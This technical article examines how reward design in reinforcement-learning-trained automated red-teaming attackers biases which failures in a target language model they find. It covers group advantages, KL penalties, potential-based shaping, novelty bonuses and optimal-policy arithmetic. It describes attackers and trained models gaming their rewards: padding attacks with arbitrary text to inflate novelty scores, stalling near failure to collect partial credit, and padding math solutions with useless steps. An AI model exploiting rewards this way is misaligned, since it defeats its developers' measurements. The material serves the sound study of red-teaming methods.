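# How Reward Design Biases Which Failures Automated Red-Teaming Agents Find

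## How red-teaming agents are trained and scored

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before anyone else does. For language models, the attack is usually a prompt, and the fault is a reply the developers did not want, such as an insult, a stranger's phone number, or advice that could hurt someone. People first did this work by hand, and still do, but automated red teaming gives part of it to a second language model. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) trained such a model by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a number, called the reward, for each attempt and shifts toward whatever brought high rewards. The model that writes the attacks is the attacker, the model under test is the target, and the classifier or language model that decides whether a reply counts as a failure is the judge.

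Developers now use such attackers in production. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained with about as much computation as some of the company's largest post-training runs, which follow a model's initial training on bulk text. OpenAI then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6.

No instrument directly measures whether a reply would do harm, so the reward is nearly always a proxy, such as a classifier's estimate that the reply is toxic. An attacker's success rate doesn't show whether training on a proxy has narrowed the kinds of failure it finds. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained several attackers against the same small chat model. One was trained to maximise a harm score, and 88.5 percent of its attacks succeeded. Another had an objective that also rewarded variety, and 86.9 percent of its attacks succeeded. But the average distance in meaning between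 successful attacks, on a scale where 0 means identical texts, was 0.031 for the harm-score attacker and 0.378 for the other, so the harm-score attacker's successes mostly repeated a few findings.

Even a varied set of attacks may expose only one kind of failure. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) warn that an attacker rewarded by a general safety classifier may elicit only profanity, even though the classifier can recognise other bad behaviour. The attacker could have a high success rate, but the testers still wouldn't know whether the target helps with crimes.

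### One training step

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply these terms to language models in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The situation is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model. The model typically receives a single reward, after the last token.

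*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes a training step in detail. The attacker receives descriptions of 96 behaviours that the target should refuse and writes 16 different attacks for each, or 1,536 in total. The target answers every attack. The judge, a classifier from a public safety benchmark, then marks each answer 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else, and that mark is the entire reward.

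Next comes the update. Within each group of 16, the training program compares every attack with its siblings by computing an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attack $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). If 4 of the 16 attacks succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one succeeds, it gets a little under +4. If all 16 fail, or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the update. This happens often early in training, when successes are rare. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports three related runs in which the share of groups with any learning signal rose from 39 percent to 89 percent over training.

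The program then adjusts the attacker's parameters so that tokens from attacks with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens from attacks with a negative advantage become less probable. Methods that change the policy directly in this way are called policy-gradient methods, and two dominate the field. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), clips each token's probability ratio, the new probability divided by the old, so that an excessively large change in one update does not improve the training objective further. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also clips the ratio, but it uses the group mean as its baseline, as in Tava's step, while PPO normally uses a separate learned estimate of expected reward. Tava sets the clipping range at 0.8 to 1.2, so once a token from a successful attack is more than 20 percent more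 probable than it was at the start of the update, raising its probability further does not improve the clipped objective.

One more ingredient is nearly universal. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\big]$$

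where $\pi$ is the attacker, $y$ the target's reply, $R(y)$ the score of that reply, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a reference model, usually the one the attacker started from. The quantity $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This is the KL penalty. It keeps the attacks close to natural language. Perez and colleagues also added it to stop the attacker from collapsing onto a single high-reward text.

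The step described so far does not compare an attack with those from earlier rounds, so a reworded version of an earlier successful attack earns the same reward as an attack that exposes a previously unseen fault.

In OpenAI's training loop, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can query the target and revise its attack before submitting, and only the final submission counts. Automatic checks give zero reward to attacks that break the rules of the exercise, for instance by altering something a real adversary could not change. The attacker faces a population of targets that train at the same time and earn reward when they resist the attack and finish their original task. One design goal is to keep the attacker from collapsing to a single style. Wallace and colleagues expect the improving targets to force some variety, since an attack stops earning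 reward once the targets resist it.

### What goes into the reward

Tava's reward has one term, but many attackers train on several at once. Some terms score the target's reply, and others score the attacker's own text.

| Term | Applies to | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | Target's reply | A classifier's probability that the reply is toxic or hateful |
| Judge probability | Target's reply | The probability a language model gives to "yes" when asked whether the reply meets a written criterion |
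| Pass/fail verdict | Target's reply | 1 if the judge counts the reply as a failure, 0 otherwise |
| Similarity to an example | Attack | Closeness to a sample attack in the attacker's instructions |
| Novelty | Attack | Distance from earlier attacks |
| Fluency | Attack | Whether the text reads as language or as gibberish |
| Length | Attack | A deduction for long attacks |

The toxicity score and the judge probability are dense rewards, meaning they give partial credit to failed attacks. If testers count an attack as successful only when the reply scores above 0.5, the threshold Zhao and colleagues use, then replies scoring 0.1 and 0.4 both come from failed attacks. The 0.4 reply still earns four times the reward, so the attacker can learn which attempts came closer. A pass/fail reward gives zero to both. Yang and colleagues note that a reward given only at the end of a text can leave a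 weak learning signal, and that designers add further terms to strengthen it, a practice called reward shaping. Padmakumar and colleagues use a mild form with three reward levels: low for output too malformed to contain an attack, slightly higher for a well-formed attack that fails, and high for one that succeeds.

How the terms combine matters as well. Hong and colleagues add theirs up with weights. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, multiply:

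$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{similarity}} \times R_{\text{novelty}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

For unsafe replies, the success term is the average of a judge's probability that the reply met the specific goal and a general moderation score. During training, the attacker makes five consecutive attempts at each goal. The reward counts similarity to the example only on the first attempt and novelty only on the later ones.

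A sum lets a high score on one term make up for a low score on another. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for novelty gets a reward of 0.5 from an equal-weight average, but only 0.09 from a product. Beutel and colleagues found that multiplying the terms worked best for keeping the attacker pursuing every aim. They added the length term because attackers had found a way to raise their novelty score without much variety, by padding attacks with arbitrary text. They kept this term between 0.5 and 1 so that a long attack could lose at most half its reward.

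### Wording, tactic and failure class

Attacks can vary in at least three ways: their wording, their tactic (such as role-play or a false claim of authority), and their failure class, which is the kind of bad behaviour they bring out in the target.

Suppose a supermarket's recipe assistant must give all quantities in grams and suggest only vegetarian dishes. An attacker writes 200 differently worded requests about soups, breads and cakes, and all of them use role-play to get the assistant to measure in cups. The testers then retrain the attacker so that it also uses false authority and requests buried in long documents. Its tactics now vary as well as its wording, but every request still produces the same failure, and the testers still don't know whether the assistant would suggest a beef stew. The attacker's success rate is 100 percent, but its coverage, the share of the target's failure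 classes that it finds, is at most one half.

Real attackers show both kinds of gap. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that, in the reinforcement-learning methods it examines, attackers could satisfy the variety terms in their reward by rewording a few tactics. Beutel and colleagues found that attacks on unrelated goals followed nearly the same pattern. A long list of failures can therefore come from a single tactic, and a developer who blocks that tactic may see the whole list disappear without having repaired much else.

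### Measuring success and variety

Attack success rate is the usual headline figure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks judged successful in eliciting undesirable behaviour. The judge only approximates the criterion the testers have in mind. Papers also differ in what they count as one attempt. Tava reports both the share of behaviours where the first attack succeeds and the share where at least one of eight does. If each attack had an independent 10 percent chance of success, those two figures would be 10 percent and 57 percent.

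For variety, three scores recur, and red-teaming papers usually compute them on the text of the attacks.

Self-BLEU, which dates to Zhu and colleagues' benchmarking platform *Texygen* (2018), measures how much the texts in a set overlap in wording. According to the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), each text gets a score for how many short word sequences it shares with the others, and Self-BLEU is the average. A lower score means the texts are more varied, though Zhao and colleagues report it on a scale where higher is better.

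Mean cosine distance is meant to measure how much attacks differ in meaning. A sentence encoder turns each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning in similar directions. The cosine distance between two attacks is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and the score averages this over all pairs. The 0.031 and 0.378 above are scores of this sort. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, call it the most commonly used embedding-based measure, though several alternatives outperformed it in their tests.

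The Vendi score estimates how many different texts a set effectively contains. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from a table $K$ of the similarities between all $n$ texts, take the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, and compute

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The result is 1 when all the texts are identical and $n$ when no two have anything in common. A set of a hundred attacks with fifty copies each of two unrelated texts scores 2. If the split is ninety to ten, the score drops to about 1.4.

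None of these numbers measures coverage, which can only be calculated against a list of failure classes. Padmakumar and colleagues come closer than most by fixing a list of goals in advance and reporting the success rate for each.

### The positions

Researchers disagree about how the reward affects what an attacker finds, and about the remedy. One position is that potential-based shaping, which adds only differences in a function of the state, cannot by itself turn an attacker toward the wrong goal, because a theorem from reinforcement learning shows that it leaves the best policies unchanged. Others blame maximisation, arguing that an attacker rewarded only for success will repeat whatever succeeded, whether the reward is pass/fail or a toxicity score. Zhao and colleagues propose that the harm score should only have to clear a threshold, so that the attacker can devote its remaining effort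 to variety. Hong and colleagues keep maximising the score but add a novelty bonus. Beutel and colleagues, and Padmakumar and colleagues, assign the attacker its goals from outside because they think a model left to choose its own will choose too few. Beutel and colleagues also reward novelty, so these remedies can be combined. Despite much of this suspicion of proxies, there is also an argument for dense rewards, which give partial credit. Some failures are so rare that an attacker with a pass/fail reward may never find one, and partial credit may be the only way to reach them.

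## The claim that shaping leaves the goal unchanged

Extra rewards can lead a learner far from the behaviour its designers intended. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a program that was learning to ride a bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding toward a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that led toward the goal.

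*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that a designer can add some kinds of rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. If red-teaming rewards had this form, a toxicity score could speed up the attacker's learning without changing which attacks are best, and something else would have to explain any narrowness in what the attacker finds. This result is the strongest reason to think that added rewards are harmless.

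### The theorem

The designer first chooses a potential, a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to every state. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 1$ a reward counts the same whenever it arrives, and the extra reward is simply the change in potential. A bicycle rewarded in this way would lose on the far side of each circle whatever it had gained on the near side.

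To prove the theorem, add up the rewards over an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, with $R_t$ as the original reward at step $t$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(R_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^tR_t\;+\;\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)\;-\;\Phi(s_0)$$

The shaping terms form a telescoping sum. Each intermediate state's potential is added when the agent enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. The agent cannot influence $\Phi(s_0)$, because the starting state is fixed before it acts. So if the term for the final state vanishes, shaping subtracts the same amount from the return of every course of action, and whichever was best before is still best.

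Klassen points out that the same identity holds for any policy, not only the best one, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent going round a loop may earn a positive shaping reward on some moves, but it can't raise its total by looping.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all of it by a positive constant, may make a worse policy optimal in some task unless the designer knows more about the task. Red-teamers usually lack that knowledge because they run the attacker to find out which failures the target has.

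### Why the potential must end at zero

The term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ goes to zero in a task that never ends, provided $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. But a red-teaming attempt ends, and the attacker's choices affect its final state.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a state with zero potential, the shaped reward is $100 + 10\gamma$ for moving to the first and $1000\gamma$ for moving to the second. For any $\gamma$ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent gets more shaped reward by ending in the state with no reward.

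An earlier proposal was to give no shaping reward on the last step. That also fails, because the states just before the end can have the same gap in potential. Grześ instead sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, so the shaping reward on the last step cancels whatever potential the agent has built up.

### A conversation that stalls

Suppose an attacker talks to the target over several turns. A judge scores each reply that isn't a failure between 0 and 1 for how close it came to being one. A failure earns 1 and ends the conversation. On path A, the replies score 0.4, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, and the attacker never succeeds. On path B, they score 0.4 and 0.7, and then the attack succeeds.

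The table compares two ways of rewarding these conversations, with $\gamma = 1$. The first adds the raw scores to the reward for success. The second uses the score as a potential, which is zero at the start and at the end.

| Turn | Path A, raw scores | Path A, potential differences | Path B, raw scores | Path B, potential differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | +0.3 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
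| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 (success) | 1 − 0.7 = +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0 | | |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0 | | |
| Close of conversation | | −0.7 | | |
| **Total** | **3.2** | **0** | **2.1** | **1** |

With raw scores, the attacker gets more reward for keeping the target close to failure than for making it fail. Even four turns of stalling would be enough, since their scores add up to 2.5. With potential differences, the totals are 0 for stalling and 1 for causing a failure, the same as under a pass/fail reward. The attacker still gets some reward early, on turns 1 and 2.

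Language models do learn to stall when the reward allows it. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to solve mathematics problems. With a reward for correct answers alone, it solved 30.58 percent of the test problems. When they added scores from a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution, the model learned to pad its solutions with useless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. Accuracy fell to 11.16 percent after one pass through the training data, from 24.90 percent before any of this training.

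When Gao and colleagues replaced the scores with differences between the scores of adjacent steps, accuracy recovered to 30.68 percent, only 0.1 points higher than with the plain reward for correct answers. The differences add up to the score of the first step, which limits how much reward the model can gain by padding. But the model can still influence that score, so the method doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions. A version that also capped the step scores reached 31.44 percent.

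Averaging the scores isn't a safe substitute. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models rewarded partly for their share of correct steps split simple operations into many tiny ones. Under another reward that divided by the number of steps, the models put the entire solution into one step and received a perfect score.

### Attacks written as a single prompt

Many red-teaming attackers don't hold conversations. They write one prompt, the target replies once, and the episode is over. If the whole prompt counts as one action, there is a starting state, which contains the attacker's instructions, and a final state, whose potential must be zero. The only shaping reward the theorem allows is therefore

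$$F = \gamma \cdot 0 - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

which is the same for every attack the attacker could write. In Tava's training step it would have no effect at all. The 16 attacks in a group start from the same instructions, so the constant disappears when the program subtracts the group's mean reward. *PhysEDA* (2026), on the automated design of circuits, makes a similar point about layouts that all start from an empty board: the initial potential is a constant, and the baseline absorbs it.

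So for a single-prompt attacker, the theorem covers only shaping terms that don't change what the attacker learns about finished prompts. If a designer used the toxicity of the reply as a potential but forgot to set it to zero at the end, the leftover term $\Phi(s_N)$ would be an ordinary toxicity bonus.

Such a bonus can change which failure class the attacker pursues. For example, one attack might get the target to insult the user, and another might get it to reveal a private phone number. If the judge counts both as successes, each earns 1 under a pass/fail reward, and an attacker that uses either one, or a mixture, is optimal. But if a toxicity classifier gives the insult 0.9 and the phone number 0.05, and the designer adds half of that score to the reward, the insult earns 1.45 and the leak 1.025. The best policy is then to elicit only insults. Longer training can't correct this, because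 it brings the attacker closer to that policy.

A heavier weight makes the problem worse. If the designer adds twice the toxicity score, the leak earns 1.1, while a rude reply with a toxicity score of 0.6 earns 1.2, even though the judge does not count it as a failure.

Likewise, a similarity term or a judge's probability changes the objective if it changes the ranking of finished attacks, whatever the designer intended. Some added terms will happen to keep the best attacks ranked highest, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, so the designer has to establish it for each reward and each target. The KL penalty also generally moves the optimum, by design. Yang and colleagues observe that each shaping term gives the policy another way to exploit the reward, and that a sparse reward leaves fewer ways to do so.

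There is also a gap between the theorem and much of red-teaming practice, because the theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the goal set by the designer's original reward. Zhao and colleagues trained their attacker to maximise a harm score, with no pass/fail reward underneath. The harm score was the goal, so valid shaping added to it would have preserved any bias it contained towards some failures over others.

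### When each token is an action

The theorem applies to more steps if each token counts as an action, as in the formulation Yang and colleagues describe. Nearly all programs that train language models this way set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1.

A half-written attack is now a state, so the designer can give it a potential, such as an estimate, based on the text so far, of the chance that the finished attack will succeed. If the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while the attacker writes a clause, the tokens in that clause earn a total of 0.3. The last step of the attack subtracts the remaining potential. The total is again the original reward minus $\Phi(s_0)$, so shaping has only moved credit between tokens.

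Whether this matters depends on how the training program assigns credit. Tava's program computes one advantage from the total reward of an attack and applies it to every token, so the shaping would cancel there too. A method that estimates the value of each partial text, as PPO normally does, can use the intermediate rewards, at least while its estimates are still poor.

Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the highest expected future reward from each state. With that potential, the best shaped return is zero from every state, which would make learning easy. But to know this function for half-written attacks, the designer would already have to know which ones lead to failures.

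Some designers may want to score the choice of token as well as the text so far. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that a potential that depends on the action shifts the learned values by different amounts for different actions, so the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses an action. Otherwise it may no longer pick the action that was best under the original reward.

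### Which failure the attacker finds first

Even where the theorem applies fully, it describes only the optimum, and training may stop long before reaching it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) states that a bad potential supplied by a language model can slow learning without limit and, in the extreme, steer exploration away from the productive states. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that the speed of learning depends on how the designer defines the potential.

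*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that, for one family of algorithms, shaping with a potential has the same effect as changing the agent's initial Q-values. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives the shaping reward with one that receives no shaping but whose table starts out higher by $\Phi(s)$ in every state $s$.

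Given the same experience, both learners change their entries by the same amounts. The unshaped learner's table already contains the potentials of the old and new states, and they affect its update just as the shaping reward affects the other learner's. The two tables differ only by an amount that is the same for every action in a state. Almost all rules for choosing actions depend only on how the actions' values compare, so under those rules the two learners also behave identically. A potential therefore works like an initial estimate of how promising each state is.

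The designer's choice of potential can determine which failures a short training run finds. For example, an attacker might have two ways to open a conversation. The first tends to make the target ruder and can end in an insult, while the second can end in a leaked phone number. Both failures earn a reward of 1. The designer uses the toxicity of the latest reply as the potential, which is 0.6 after the first opening and 0.05 after the second, and correctly sets it to zero at the end. All Q-values start at zero, and each update moves an estimate halfway toward its new target. After the attacker has tried each opening once, its estimate is 0.3 for the first and 0.025 for the second.

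An attacker that usually takes the higher estimate now goes back to the first opening. It will switch to the second only if enough unsuccessful conversations lower that estimate. If it finds the insult first, it gets a reward of 1 and has little reason to look elsewhere. The optimum is unchanged, since insults and leaks still receive the same reward. But the testers would get a list of insults, when a different potential might have led the attacker to leaks.

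Wiewiora cites earlier results on how long this delay can be in tasks where the agent must reach a goal. If the initial values are too low, the time before the agent first reaches the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic initial values, the growth is only polynomial, at least in deterministic tasks. These results concern Q-learning and its relatives. The attackers described so far mostly use policy-gradient methods, so the exact equivalence doesn't carry over to them, but they face the same practical risk because they also learn only from the attacks they sample.

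### Novelty bonuses that cancel out

Novelty bonuses are a form of intrinsic motivation, the practice in reinforcement learning of rewarding an agent for exploring. Perhaps they can, like a potential, influence the search without moving the optimum, but they can also go wrong in much the same way as the bicycle reward. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for reaching places where it could not predict what would happen next got stuck watching a screen of random images.

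In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) found a way to make most of these bonuses policy-invariant. The agent receives its bonuses as usual during the episode, and on the last step the training program subtracts their total, adjusted for discounting. The bonus may depend on the agent's whole history, but not on actions it has yet to take. In a more general version, the program can subtract each bonus after a fixed delay instead of waiting for the end.

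They tested the idea in a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a corner. Reaching the corner earned 1. Each visit to a position also earned a bonus of $\alpha/n$, where $n$ counts the visits to that position during the episode. An agent on its $n$th visit gains by waiting one step before moving on if

$$1-\gamma < \frac{\alpha}{n+1}$$

The left side is the reward lost by reaching the corner one step later, and the right side is the bonus for staying. With $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\alpha = 0.02$, an agent on its first visit loses 0.005 and gains 0.01, so it waits.

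With these settings, an agent without any bonus never learned to reach the corner reliably. The agent with the plain bonus learned the task but took 60.5 steps on average. Making the bonus invariant helped, with the average falling to 51.8 steps when the bonuses were deducted at the end and to 37.1 when each one was deducted after ten steps. Both of these versions first subtracted the average bonus from each bonus. Without that adjustment, the agent whose bonuses were deducted at the end never learned the task, even though its bonus was also invariant.

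*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods on a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards are so rare that an agent has trouble finding any without a bonus. None of the earlier policy-invariant methods beat the plain novelty bonus, and the agent that had its bonuses deducted at the end never scored. The final deduction has to undo the discount, so it grows exponentially with the length of the episode. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus from the first of 1,000 steps becomes a deduction about 23,000 times as large. Language-model training would usually avoid this problem because it sets $\gamma$ to 1.

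Another method faded the bonus to zero by the halfway point of training. The agent did well at first, but it got worse as the bonus faded and never recovered, apparently because it still needed the bonus.

Their own method corrects the bonus only when it would change which actions are preferable under the original reward. The most successful variant, which phased in this correction gradually, beat the plain bonus. So a bonus can preserve the optimum and still help with a hard search, though the correction depends on the agent's estimates of future reward, which are poor early in training.

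None of this transfers well to an attacker that writes single prompts. Its episode has one step, so the program would add the novelty bonus and subtract it in that same step, leaving no bonus. The newer method has the same problem because, in its ideal form, it adjusts the bonuses until all actions that are optimal under the original reward have equal total returns. With a pass/fail reward, repeating a successful attack for the hundredth time would then have the same total return as discovering a new failure.

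Testers who want coverage should not want shaping to leave the goal unchanged. Under a pass/fail reward, an attacker that sends the same successful prompt every time is optimal, and so is one that spreads its attempts over fifty different failures. A bonus that doesn't change which attackers are optimal keeps the two tied, whereas a novelty bonus is meant to make the second score higher. If the testers care about variety, the original reward left out part of what they wanted, and a bonus that preserves its optimum doesn't correct the omission.

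Invariance makes more sense for partial credit than for novelty rewards. When testers have assigned a specific goal and the attacker pursues it over several turns, a score for getting closer is only meant to guide the attacker there. Computing that score as a difference in potential keeps the attacker from profiting by collecting partial credit instead of reaching the goal. Novelty is part of the goal, so its reward has to change the ranking of attacks, and the designer has to decide by how much.

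Multiplying the terms, as Beutel and colleagues do, can limit the change. With a strictly pass/fail success term, every failed attack would earn zero however novel it was, and novelty would only reorder the successes. But their success term is graded, so novelty can outweigh a lower success score. An attack that scores 0.5 for success and 0.9 for novelty gets 0.45 from those two terms, while a familiar attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.3 for novelty gets 0.27.

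## The claim that maximising any reward narrows the attacks

Potential-based shaping does not change which attackers are best. But some researchers argue that maximising any reward narrows the attacks, and if they are right, the best attackers may use a narrow range of attacks even without shaping.

### Questions about being invisible

The earliest evidence comes from Perez and colleagues, who wanted questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. They started with a language model that had not been trained for the task and had it continue a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote 500,000 questions, and 3.7 percent of them drew a reply that a classifier judged offensive. The researchers then trained the model on the questions that had worked, followed by reinforcement learning with three strengths of KL penalty. Under the weakest penalty, more than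 40 percent of the questions drew offensive replies, but 78 percent of all the questions it wrote contained the word "invisible". The model had learned to ask mostly what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, because the chatbot tended to answer such questions offensively.

Perez and colleagues also compared 2,598 opening questions that paid workers had written to provoke a chatbot with the same number from each automated method. Under the strongest of the three penalties, the reinforcement-learning attacker's questions were about as varied in wording as the human ones and drew offensive replies about as often. So reinforcement learning didn't have to produce a narrower set than people did. The human questions had their own bias, since 36 percent were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19 percent of the reinforcement-learning attackers' questions. Of the 100 phrases most strongly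 linked to offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human dataset.

These attackers chose their own topics, and their reward rose with the classifier's confidence that a reply was offensive. The result therefore can't show whether the questions narrowed because of maximisation alone or because the classifier scored some offensive replies higher than others.

### What a perfectly trained attacker would do

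One way to separate the two is to work out which attacker is best under the standard objective, the reward minus a KL penalty. Write $x$ for an attack and $R(x)$ for its average reward over the replies the target might give. The best attacker has the probabilities $\pi(x)$ that maximise

$$\sum_x \pi(x)R(x)\;-\;\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$$

where the probabilities must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(x)$ to zero gives

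$$R(x)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0$$

The terms $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are the same for every attack, so they only affect the overall scale. Rearranging,

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best attacker is the starting model with each attack's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) adds that any other attacker $\pi$ falls short of the maximum by exactly $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$.

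For two attacks, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_2)}\;e^{(R(x_1)-R(x_2))/\beta}$$

If two attacks earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in the starting model. Suppose the starting model writes 1,000 attacks, of which 90 draw an insult, 10 draw a leaked phone number and 900 fail. Under a pass/fail reward with $\beta=0.1$, each success becomes about 22,000 times as likely relative to each failure, so nearly every attack now succeeds. Out of 1,000 new attacks, about 900 draw an insult and 100 draw a leaked phone number. Both are about ten times as common as before, and the ratio between them is still nine to one.

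So in principle, maximising a pass/fail reward neither narrows nor widens the set of successful attacks. A diversity score computed over all attacks may still fall. The 900 failed attacks probably covered many subjects, and removing them can shrink the average distance between attacks, even though the attacker still finds every failure in the target model that it found before.

Graded scores change the proportions. Perez and colleagues rewarded their attacker with $-\log(1-r)$, where $r$ is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. Their weakest penalty put a weight of 0.3 on the KL term and 0.7 on the reward, equivalent to $\beta = 0.3/0.7 \approx 0.43$. The table shows the factor by which the best attacker would favour the first of two questions that the starting model is equally likely to write. The first draws a reply that scores 0.96, and the second draws one that scores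 0.83.

| Reward | First question | Second question | Factor at $\beta=0.43$ | Factor at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, threshold 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raw score $r$ | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.7 |
| $-\log(1-r)$ | 3.22 | 1.77 | 29 | 1.9 million |

The logarithmic reward depends on how far the classifier's score falls short of 1, which is 0.04 for the first reply and 0.17 for the second. The first gap is less than a quarter of the second, and the exponential turns that ratio into a factor of 29. Testers reading the two replies might see no important difference between them.

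The same arithmetic applies between failure classes. If an insult scores 0.9 for toxicity and a leaked phone number scores 0.05, with the raw score as reward and $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the ratio of insults to leaks by about 4,900.

This analysis assumes an idealised attacker that can set the probability of every text separately and has trained until it can't improve any further. Perez and colleagues' attacker had not reached that optimum, so the factor of 29 isn't an estimate of how biased it was. But it does indicate that rescaling a score, without changing how it ranks replies, can make an attacker much narrower.

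When the target's replies are random, as they usually are, even a pass/fail reward has a different average for each attack, depending on how often the attack works. If one attack makes the target fail nine times in ten and another six times in ten, their average rewards are 0.9 and 0.6. At $\beta=0.43$, the best attacker favours the first by a factor of 2, and at $\beta=0.005$ by a factor of about $10^{26}$. Rewarding reliability is easier to defend than rewarding a classifier's confidence, but testers would still want to know about a failure that occurs in six conversations out of ten.

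### How group scaling enlarges small gaps

Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it can turn small gaps in reward into large advantages. Take a group of four attacks that all succeed, with judge scores of 0.95, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99. The mean is 0.97 and the standard deviation about 0.016, so the advantages are about −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. Training then makes two successful attacks less likely because they scored 0.01 or 0.02 below the mean. Scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 would produce the same advantages. Under a pass/fail reward, the four successful attacks would all have an advantage of zero.

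The effect is weaker when the group includes failures. With four failures scored 0 alongside those four successes, the standard deviation rises to 0.49, every success gets an advantage between 0.96 and 1.04, and the differences among them hardly matter. The scaling therefore separates successes from one another most late in training, when few failures remain. Some of the differences it enlarges then may be noise in the judge's scores.

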